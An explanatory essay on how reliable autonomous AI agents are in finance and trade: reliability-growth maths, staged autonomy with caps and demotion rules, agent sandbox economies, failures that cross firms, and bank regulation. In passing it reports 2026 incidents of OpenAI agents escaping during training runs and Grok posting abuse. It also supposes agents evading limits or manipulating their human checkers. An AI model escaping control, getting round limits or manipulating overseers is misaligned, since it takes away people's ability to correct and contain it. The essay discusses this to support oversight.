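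Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory with the high-reliability school in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with US nuclear weapons. He found more close calls than he had expected, and found that organisations sometimes covered up mistakes instead of learning from them. He thought this evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. Yet none of the close calls led to an accidental nuclear war, so a high-reliability theorist can count the same history as a success.

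Whether people can keep recovering from agents' failures depends partly on what the agents can do. Joshua Saxe, who previously worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's test was a normal one, of a kind people had run for years, but that the models had become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems. The disclosed damage was limited, so people could still learn from this failure.

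### Who gains from a repair

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project doubts that caution will govern AI adoption, arguing that the boldest users determine its pace. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owner took it down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions after it returned. The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and limits are valuable, but mainly while AI is still close to human ability.

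An agent can also cause harm that the firm running it has no reason to fix, such as profitable market manipulation. Only a regulator or a lawsuit can then give the firm a reason to fix it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions have much less reason to serve people, even if no AI tries to seize power. As one institution serves people less, it can make the others harder to correct. For example, companies that no longer need workers could lobby a government that no longer needs those workers' taxes.

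For now, people own the money that agents spend, and they can close an account or sue. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about an economy that doesn't exist yet, and it assumes that people won't use their votes and property in time to protect their position, which is hard to test in advance. Its argument would hold even if failures were visible and repairable, as long as the people who wanted them repaired no longer had the power to make that happen.

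### How fast repairs should reduce failures

Even if all five premises hold, repairs take time to work. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield show how much improvement to expect in the worst case.

Suppose a fault causes λ failures a year on average, at random times, and engineers remove it the first time it causes one. The chance that it is still there after T years is e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. Its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is therefore λ × e^(−λT). After ten years, this gives:

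| How often the fault causes a failure | Chance it is still there | Expected failures a year from it |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 0.005% | 0.00005 |
| Once in 10 years | 37% | 0.037 |
| Once in 1,000 years | 99% | 0.001 |

Engineers have almost certainly removed the frequent fault. The rarest one is probably still there but does little harm. The worst case lies in between. Differentiating λ × e^(−λT) with respect to λ gives e^(−λT) × (1 − λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T. No fault can therefore contribute more than 1/(eT), and for N faults:

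expected failures a year ≤ N/(eT)

An agent-year is one agent working for one year, so 1,000 identical agents can gain 1,000 agent-years of experience in one year. An agent with 50 faults would have at most about 1.8 failures a year after 10 agent-years of experience, and at most about 0.018 a year, or one every 54 years, after 1,000.

Firms running the same agent gain this benefit only if each repair reaches all of them. Suppose 1,000 firms each run one copy for a year. If they share every repair, the limit is about 18 failures in total. If each firm repairs only its own copy, the limit is about 18 per firm, or 18,000 in total. This difference is probably the simplest argument for sharing incident reports.

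Bishop and Bloomfield compared the formula with test data from three programs that had 31 different faults in total. Most of the times between failures were longer than the formula's minimum. They expect the formula to overstate the failure rate of most realistic software by less than a factor of ten. But they knew the number of faults because testing had already found them, while someone buying a new agent has to guess that number.

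### Where agents break the assumptions

The formula assumes that engineers notice and correctly repair a fault the first time it causes a failure, that each repair doesn't affect the other faults, and that people keep using the software in the same way. All of these assumptions can fail for AI agents.

When a firm changes models, engineers can learn little about the new model's faults from the old model's 1,000 agent-years. If the new model has 50 faults of its own, the limit after its first agent-year is back at 18 failures a year.

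New tasks have a similar effect. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, gives the example of a small program with a shared section and two branches, all of the same length. During testing, 99% of runs use one branch and 1% use the other. If real users then split evenly between them, the less-tested branch runs 50 times as often, and the limit for the whole program rises about 17-fold. For the agent with 1,000 agent-years behind it, the limit would rise from one failure every 54 years to one every three. A company could cause such a jump by giving many foreign invoices to an agent that has handled almost only domestic ones. An agent built on a language model doesn't divide neatly into branches, so the factor of 17 is only an illustration. If the new pattern of use continues and engineers keep making repairs, the limit eventually falls back.

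Attackers trigger faults deliberately. Ordinary customers might run into a certain weakness once in 1,000 years, but a thief who finds it can use it every day until someone notices. So a long period without failures mainly shows that no one has found the weakness yet.

Repairs can also add new faults. If a repair adds one in year 990, engineers have had only ten years to find it by year 1,000. That fault alone could cause up to 0.037 failures a year, twice the limit for all 50 original faults combined. Such faults matter less in the long run, provided engineers stop adding them.

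If each fault must cause d failures before engineers understand it, the limit becomes Nd/(eT), so the limit is five times as high when each repair requires five failures. A fault that nobody reports, such as an agent giving money away, may never be repaired.

Counting an agent's faults may not make sense. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that if software had infinitely many infinitely small faults, testing and repair would leave its failure rate unchanged. A language model that can misread a request in endless ways may be closer to this than ordinary software is. By contrast, a gateway that compares an order with five stored numbers may have no faults at all. Their later paper, *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, shows that a program which probably has no faults can have a high chance of running for any length of time without failing. So a firm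 can have much more confidence in the gateway than in the agent whose orders it checks.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose an agent pays 100,000 invoices in a year without a mistake. The reasoning behind requiring 59 clean runs after a repair applies here too. Statisticians approximate it with the rule of three: after n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

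For this agent, the limit is three wrong payments in the next 100,000. A year without failures therefore cannot rule out an average of almost three failures a year, however many payments the agent made. That limit is acceptable if a failure costs $200, but not if it could cost $5 million.

The trials also have to resemble the agent's future work. Bishop and Povyakalo explain in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* that the number of tests of each kind should be proportional to how often that kind comes up in use. 10,000 trades in one calm week are far from independent trials, because they all took place in the same market.

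*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if a system has run for t years without failing, and there is no other evidence about its reliability, it has only about an even chance of running for another t years without failing. Its chance of lasting s more years is t/(t + s). After one year without failure, an agent has a 50% chance of a second but only a 9% chance of ten more. Its owner would need nine years without failure to be 90% sure of the next, and few agents will keep the same model for that long.

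Other evidence, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof, can justify more confidence, but someone still has to judge how good that evidence is. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) conclude in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that expert judgement will inevitably remain important, because claims about reliability are rarely certain.

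A system can run well for years and still contain many faults. *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (Edward Adams, 1984) analyses failures in nine IBM products. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use on one machine. Around 2% of the faults caused a failure at least once every five years, and these accounted for most of the failures. Adams concluded that customers were often better off without the fixes for rare faults, because any fix might introduce a new fault.

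This advice suits a company with one machine. But if software runs in 70,000 accounts, about as many as Robinhood's customers had opened for their agents by July 2026, a fault that causes one failure in every 5,000 years of running would cause about 14 failures a year. If a market event triggered the fault in every account at once, there might be no failures for decades and then 70,000 in one morning.

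### Fewer failures, larger losses

A firm that counts failures can believe that its agent is getting safer while its expected loss goes up. Suppose an agent manages $1 million and has two faults. Fault A loses $1,000 about 100 times a year. Fault B loses half the account about once in 20 years. The firm repairs A, sees almost no further failures and decides to trust the agent with $10 million:

| Situation | Failures a year | Expected loss a year |
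|---|---|---|
| Both faults, $1 million account | 100.05 | $125,000 |
| Only fault B, $1 million account | 0.05 | $25,000 |
| Only fault B, $10 million account | 0.05 | $250,000 |

The repair was worthwhile because it cut the expected loss by 80%. Enlarging the account then raised the expected loss to twice its original level, even though the number of failures had fallen by more than 99.9%. There is a 78% chance that fault B will cause no failure in the next five years, in which case the decision to enlarge the account will look wise during that time.

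If firms in a market share repairs, each agent fails less often, so more firms may adopt the same agent and give it more money. Those firms would then all share any fault that remains.

### What the record shows

Trading firms have repeated one another's mistakes. In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Tokyo meant to sell one share of J-Com for 610,000 yen, but offered 610,000 shares, about 42 times as many as existed, for one yen each. Mizuho lost roughly 40 billion yen, or about $340 million. In 2022 a Citigroup trader also typed a number into the wrong field. Knight Capital's disaster in 2012 came less than a year after leftover test data caused a smaller loss at the firm. These cases show that a well-known failure doesn't automatically lead other firms, or even the same firm, to fix similar weaknesses, but they can't establish whether such errors have become more or less common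 per trade, because nobody has counted the orders that limits blocked.

Market rules are better evidence for the optimists. After the Flash Crash and after August 2015, regulators had detailed trading records and the power to change the rules, and they used both. But the last fix for the problems of August 2015 took four and a half years. That delay is acceptable for a rule about price bands, which can stay useful for decades, but an AI agent's model would probably be replaced several times before a fix that slow arrived.

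Project Vend shows that fixes to an agent can work within months, at least for ordinary sales. But conditions were unusually favourable because the losses were small, the customers were colleagues and Anthropic wanted to find failures. People could still deliberately cheat the later version, so its improvement in ordinary sales is weak evidence of how it would handle fraud.

The agent incidents of 2026 are the most direct evidence about advanced agents, and they are less encouraging. OpenAI's changes in August didn't prevent another escape in September, though they may have prevented others. One escape in the roughly three weeks after OpenAI's largest training run restarted is consistent with a long-run average anywhere from one escape every 40 such periods to five or six per period. To narrow that range, outsiders would need to know how many agents OpenAI ran before and after the August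 changes, and how many escaped.

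## What must be in place before agents get more autonomy

A clean record is weak evidence about rare, expensive failures, so a firm needs stronger evidence before it gives an agent more authority. One approach is staged autonomy, in which the agent starts by reading and recommending, then takes small, reversible actions, and then larger ones. The agent moves to the next stage only on evidence that the firm specified in advance, and the firm can move it back.

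### One agent in three stages

Suppose a company's agent handles 400 supplier invoices a day, 300 of them for $500 or less and the rest for up to $5,000. The agent pays from its own bank account. Each morning the company tops up the account, after a separate program has matched the previous day's payments to purchase orders. All the numbers are illustrative:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Exposure cap (account balance) | Record needed to enter |
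|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read-only | Recommend payments, which a person then makes | $0 | None |
| 2. Small and reversible | Pay existing suppliers up to $500 each, after a one-day hold | $40,000 | 3,000 correct recommendations in a row |
| 3. Larger | Pay existing suppliers up to $5,000 each, after a one-day hold | $200,000 | 30,000 correct payments in a row, no planted fake invoice paid, and a successful stop drill |

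By the rule of three, 3,000 correct recommendations suggest an error rate below about 1 in 1,000. In stage 2, with 300 payments a day and a loss of no more than $500 per error, the expected loss is therefore at most about $150 a day. In stage 3, with 400 payments a day and a loss of up to $5,000 per error, the same record would put the limit at about $2,000 a day. A record of 30,000 correct payments would lower that limit to about $200. To keep the expected loss about the same when the possible loss per payment rises tenfold, the record has to grow about tenfold too.

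Those 30,000 payments are all small, and larger invoices may contain different traps. During stage 2, the agent should therefore keep recommending what to do with larger invoices so that staff can score those recommendations separately.

At 300 payments a day, the record takes 100 working days to build, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Rerunning the saved invoices through the new model takes only a day or two, but it doesn't show how that model would respond to a thief who changes tactics.

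A demotion rule could have the gateway move the agent down one stage if it makes four wrong payments in a batch of 10,000, if its log stops recording, or if someone changes its model, tools or instructions. If the agent tries to get around a limit, the gateway would move it straight back to read-only. Only a person could move the agent up.

Demoting the agent after every error would be too strict. An agent that errs once in 10,000 payments would make a mistake about every 25 working days, and staff would soon ignore the rule. If demotion instead requires four errors in a batch, this agent has about a 2% chance of demotion in each batch. If its error rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the chance is 99%.

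A demotion also has to reach the agent in time. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that negotiates for several days to buy server hardware. Partway through, its principal cuts the agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the buyer must use the marketplace's dispute process. A gateway that checks the current limit before every commitment would have prevented this.

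Finally, somebody has to be able to take over the agent's work. A company that has dismissed its payments staff can't in practice return to stage 1, even if its demotion rule requires it.

### Markets that only agents use

Staged autonomy limits individual agents, but problems can also spread between them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers how to contain such problems in a "sandbox economy", a set of digital markets where agents trade with one another. A sandbox is permeable if events inside it can affect the human economy and vice versa. The researchers expect a large and highly permeable sandbox to emerge by accident unless people design something else. If nothing separates the two economies, agents are simply participating in the human one, as agents used by Robinhood customers already do.

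One possible barrier is a separate currency. In one of the paper's scenarios, two people's assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One assistant gives way and receives agent currency from the other, which it can spend on something its user cares about more. People could swap agent currency for ordinary money through a supervised exchange.

Suppose the exchange converts at most $50,000 a day. If a fault inflates sandbox prices, agents can move only that much of the false wealth into ordinary markets each day. But the same limit would keep people from withdrawing their money quickly during a crash.

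In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues add controls on what may cross the boundary:

- **Information coming in** passes through vetted connections, so agents can't browse the web freely.
- **Actions going out**, such as payments, messages and running code, wait for a person's approval.
- **Owners** verify their legal identity, and the market ties each agent's cryptographic identity to its owner.
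- **Bonds** cover high-consequence tasks. An agent deposits money before it starts, and loses it if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.

Tomašev and colleagues call the main difficulty the "leakage problem". An agent market is valuable because it affects the real world, so a completely sealed one would be useless, but every connection to the real world could also let a failure spread beyond the market. Human approval would be expensive in a busy market, and they warn that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people checking it.

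Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so agents with fewer checks could drive safer ones out of the market. Researchers have proposed certificates that would let safer agents charge more, but they acknowledge that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

No single company controls how permeable the boundary is. A broker that kept its customers' agents in a sandbox might lose those customers to one that connected agents directly to an exchange. Several brokers have already made such connections, so a separate market for trading agents would take away access that customers now have. Both papers offer designs rather than results from a working market. A more realistic use of a sandbox, which *Virtual Agent Economies* also mentions, is to require agents in higher-risk sectors to pass tests in a sealed one before they deal with real customers.

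### What no single firm can see or stop

Reid and colleagues wrote their August 2026 framework for the Australian government. They distinguish three settings, according to how much governance the agents have in common:

| Setting | Who can impose controls |
|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation |
| Several organisations share a marketplace or agreement | Each organisation for its own agents, and the marketplace for what passes between them |
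| Agents meet on the open internet | Each organisation for its own agents; anything more depends on voluntary cooperation |

Suppose a retailer's agent orders 100 "units" of a lamp from a wholesaler. The retailer means 100 lamps, but the wholesaler's agent takes a unit to be a box of 12 and orders 1,200 lamps from a manufacturer's agent. The manufacturer ships them that afternoon.

The retailer's monitor shows an ordinary order for 100 units, because the retailer can't see the wholesaler's purchase. Each company's log shows its own agent following instructions, so nobody can find the cause without combining the logs. If the retailer notices a problem and uses its kill switch, its own agent stops but the lamps keep moving. The retailer couldn't easily have found the fault in testing either, because it doesn't have a copy of the wholesaler's agent.

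A marketplace could require members to define "unit" in the same way, test their agents together and wait an hour before an order becomes binding. It could also have each company sign its part of a shared log. Reid and colleagues point out that a signature commits the company to its version of events but doesn't prove that an action happened.

On the open internet, no one can require any of this. The technical standards for agent identities are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues them. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for agents, that identified only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. A thousand good reviews from agents on such a network could all come from one person. There is also no agreed way to halt agents across several platforms, and it is unclear whether a company that did so would be legally protected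 from claims over the disruption.

An agent's stage should therefore depend on whom it deals with. The company in the first example might let its agent pay up to $5,000 to suppliers in a well-run marketplace, but keep it read-only with suppliers it finds on the open web.

### What SR 26-2 leaves out

On 17 April 2026, three US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which is the risk of losses from relying on a faulty or misused model. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2.

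In a footnote to SR 26-2, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own risk management should guide the controls on anything the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software. Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to score loan applicants, an agent to read the score and pay out loans, and a fixed rule to block loans above $50,000. The guidance covers the scoring model, but not the agent or the rule that limits it.

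Two *American Banker* articles disagreed about what the exclusion means. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argued that it leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves, while *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argued that banks still have to govern it. The original text supports both readings, because it gives no advice on agents but the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

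The exclusion also matters less because SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers. Its approach to those models is still useful for agents. Under that approach, banks should generally validate a model before using it, and if they urgently need it sooner, they should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies also planned to request information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents, but they do not appear to have done so. On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a separate framework for its examiners, which covers agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence", and includes illustrative risk tiers. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists limits on permissions, human approval, records for reconstructing an agent's actions, and ways to suspend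 the agent or reverse harm. But the framework creates no new requirements, so examiners may ask hard questions of a bank that has no tested way to stop its agent, even though the bank has not broken a new rule.

### New rules or better use of old ones

Most financial rules are technology-neutral, meaning they apply to a firm whatever tools it uses. In her June speech, Breeden said regulators must keep asking whether such rules "remain sufficient", and that agents may need more sophisticated systems of governance and accountability, as Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reported. She did not propose a particular rule.

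In January, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm". *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the Bank rejected this in a letter published in April. The Bank said it was running simulations and analysing scenarios, focusing on whether agents would sell together in a crisis. Its Financial Policy Committee had concluded that firms weren't yet using agents in ways that threatened the whole system, though this could change rapidly.

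The Bank was studying the problem, but a simulation doesn't restrict what any firm's agents may do. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, gave the Bank some credit and was more critical of the Treasury. UK law lets regulators oversee "critical third parties", suppliers the financial system depends on, but the Treasury had not yet designated any AI or cloud company. A minister said she expected the first designation decisions in 2026.

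The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large financial firms in Europe, Asia and the US, argued for relying on existing rules in its July response to the Financial Stability Board. GFMA (2026) wants firms to manage AI through the risk systems they already have, with additions only where AI creates a new problem. It opposes requiring human oversight in every case and argues that automated checks may work better for low-risk tasks. It also wants supervisors to judge whether oversight works in practice rather than whether a review step exists, so approving 400 invoices with one click would not count as effective oversight.

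GFMA prefers existing rules, which is unsurprising because its members would pay for any new ones. But its response also contains some of the best evidence that existing rules won't be enough. GFMA says that approval before deployment is insufficient for systems whose abilities can change afterwards, and that banks often can't get the information they need from AI providers and lack the bargaining power to demand it. In many countries, financial regulators have no direct authority over those providers, so applying bank rules more strictly wouldn't solve this. GFMA itself points to the UK's critical third parties regime as one way to get the information, so its position is closer to Hillier's than its preference for existing rules suggests.

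GFMA welcomed the Board's recognition that not adopting AI can itself create risks. A bank that waits a year to use a good fraud-detection agent loses money to fraud the agent would have caught. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reported that the FDIC has asked how its examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption from controlled experiments without deterring banks from useful technology. A written plan with stages, caps and a demotion rule would give examiners something concrete to check.

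Waiting to write rules can also be risky, because firms may come to depend on agents before anyone has tested how to stop them. Michael Woodbridge of the accounting firm Grant Thornton said that adoption was often outpacing firms' ability to put controls in place (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026).

Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. This is probably right for an agent that works inside one bank, but less convincing in the case of the wholesaler's lamps, because an examiner at the retailer's bank can't inspect the wholesaler's agent. The case for new rules is therefore strongest for AI providers and the connections between firms.

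### Six gaps to close

Most of the missing pieces already have a proposed remedy, but few have evidence that the remedy works. The tests in the last column are suggestions:

| Gap | Proposed remedy | Does it exist? | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a failure across firms | Shared identities and signed logs (Reid and colleagues) | In parts, such as signed payment mandates | Investigators trace an error planted in a chain of five firms |
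| Data for supervisors | Monitoring across all agents in a market (Reid and colleagues); more disclosure by AI providers (GFMA) | Supervisors question banks, but have no routine view of which agents share a model | A supervisor can list every firm using a faulty model within an hour |
| Tested stops | Standard ways to stop an agent and everything it delegated (Tomašev and colleagues) | Within some firms, but not across platforms | Surprise drills leave no open orders or delegated tasks |
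| Settled liability | Contracts that name an arbitrator and the evidence that counts (Reid and colleagues) | In some companies' terms; the law remains unclear | Similar disputes end the same way, and customers know beforehand who pays |
| Comparable incident data | Common categories for AI failures, building on the Financial Stability Board's reporting format, FIRE (GFMA) | The format exists, but agreed AI categories do not | Two regulators classify the same 100 incidents alike, and firms also report how many actions their agents took |
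| Independent checks | Trained overseers with power to intervene (Tomašev and colleagues) | Some internal audits and outside investigations, usually with the firm's cooperation | Checkers find planted faults that the firm missed, and can publish what they find |

A firm can start on tested stops on its own, and a marketplace can require signed logs for entry. Liability rules need courts or legislators and may take longest. Until then, insurance may not cover the losses. The first American Banker article cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left significant gaps in cover. There were probably very few such lawsuits in 2021, so the percentage makes the growth look larger than it was.

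Some remedies depend on others, so the sequence matters. A law that made the careless party pay for the 1,100 unwanted lamps would be hard to apply if nobody could show which agent misread "unit". Tracing failures across firms is therefore a good place to start. A marketplace could test it with a few volunteers and a deliberately incorrect order.
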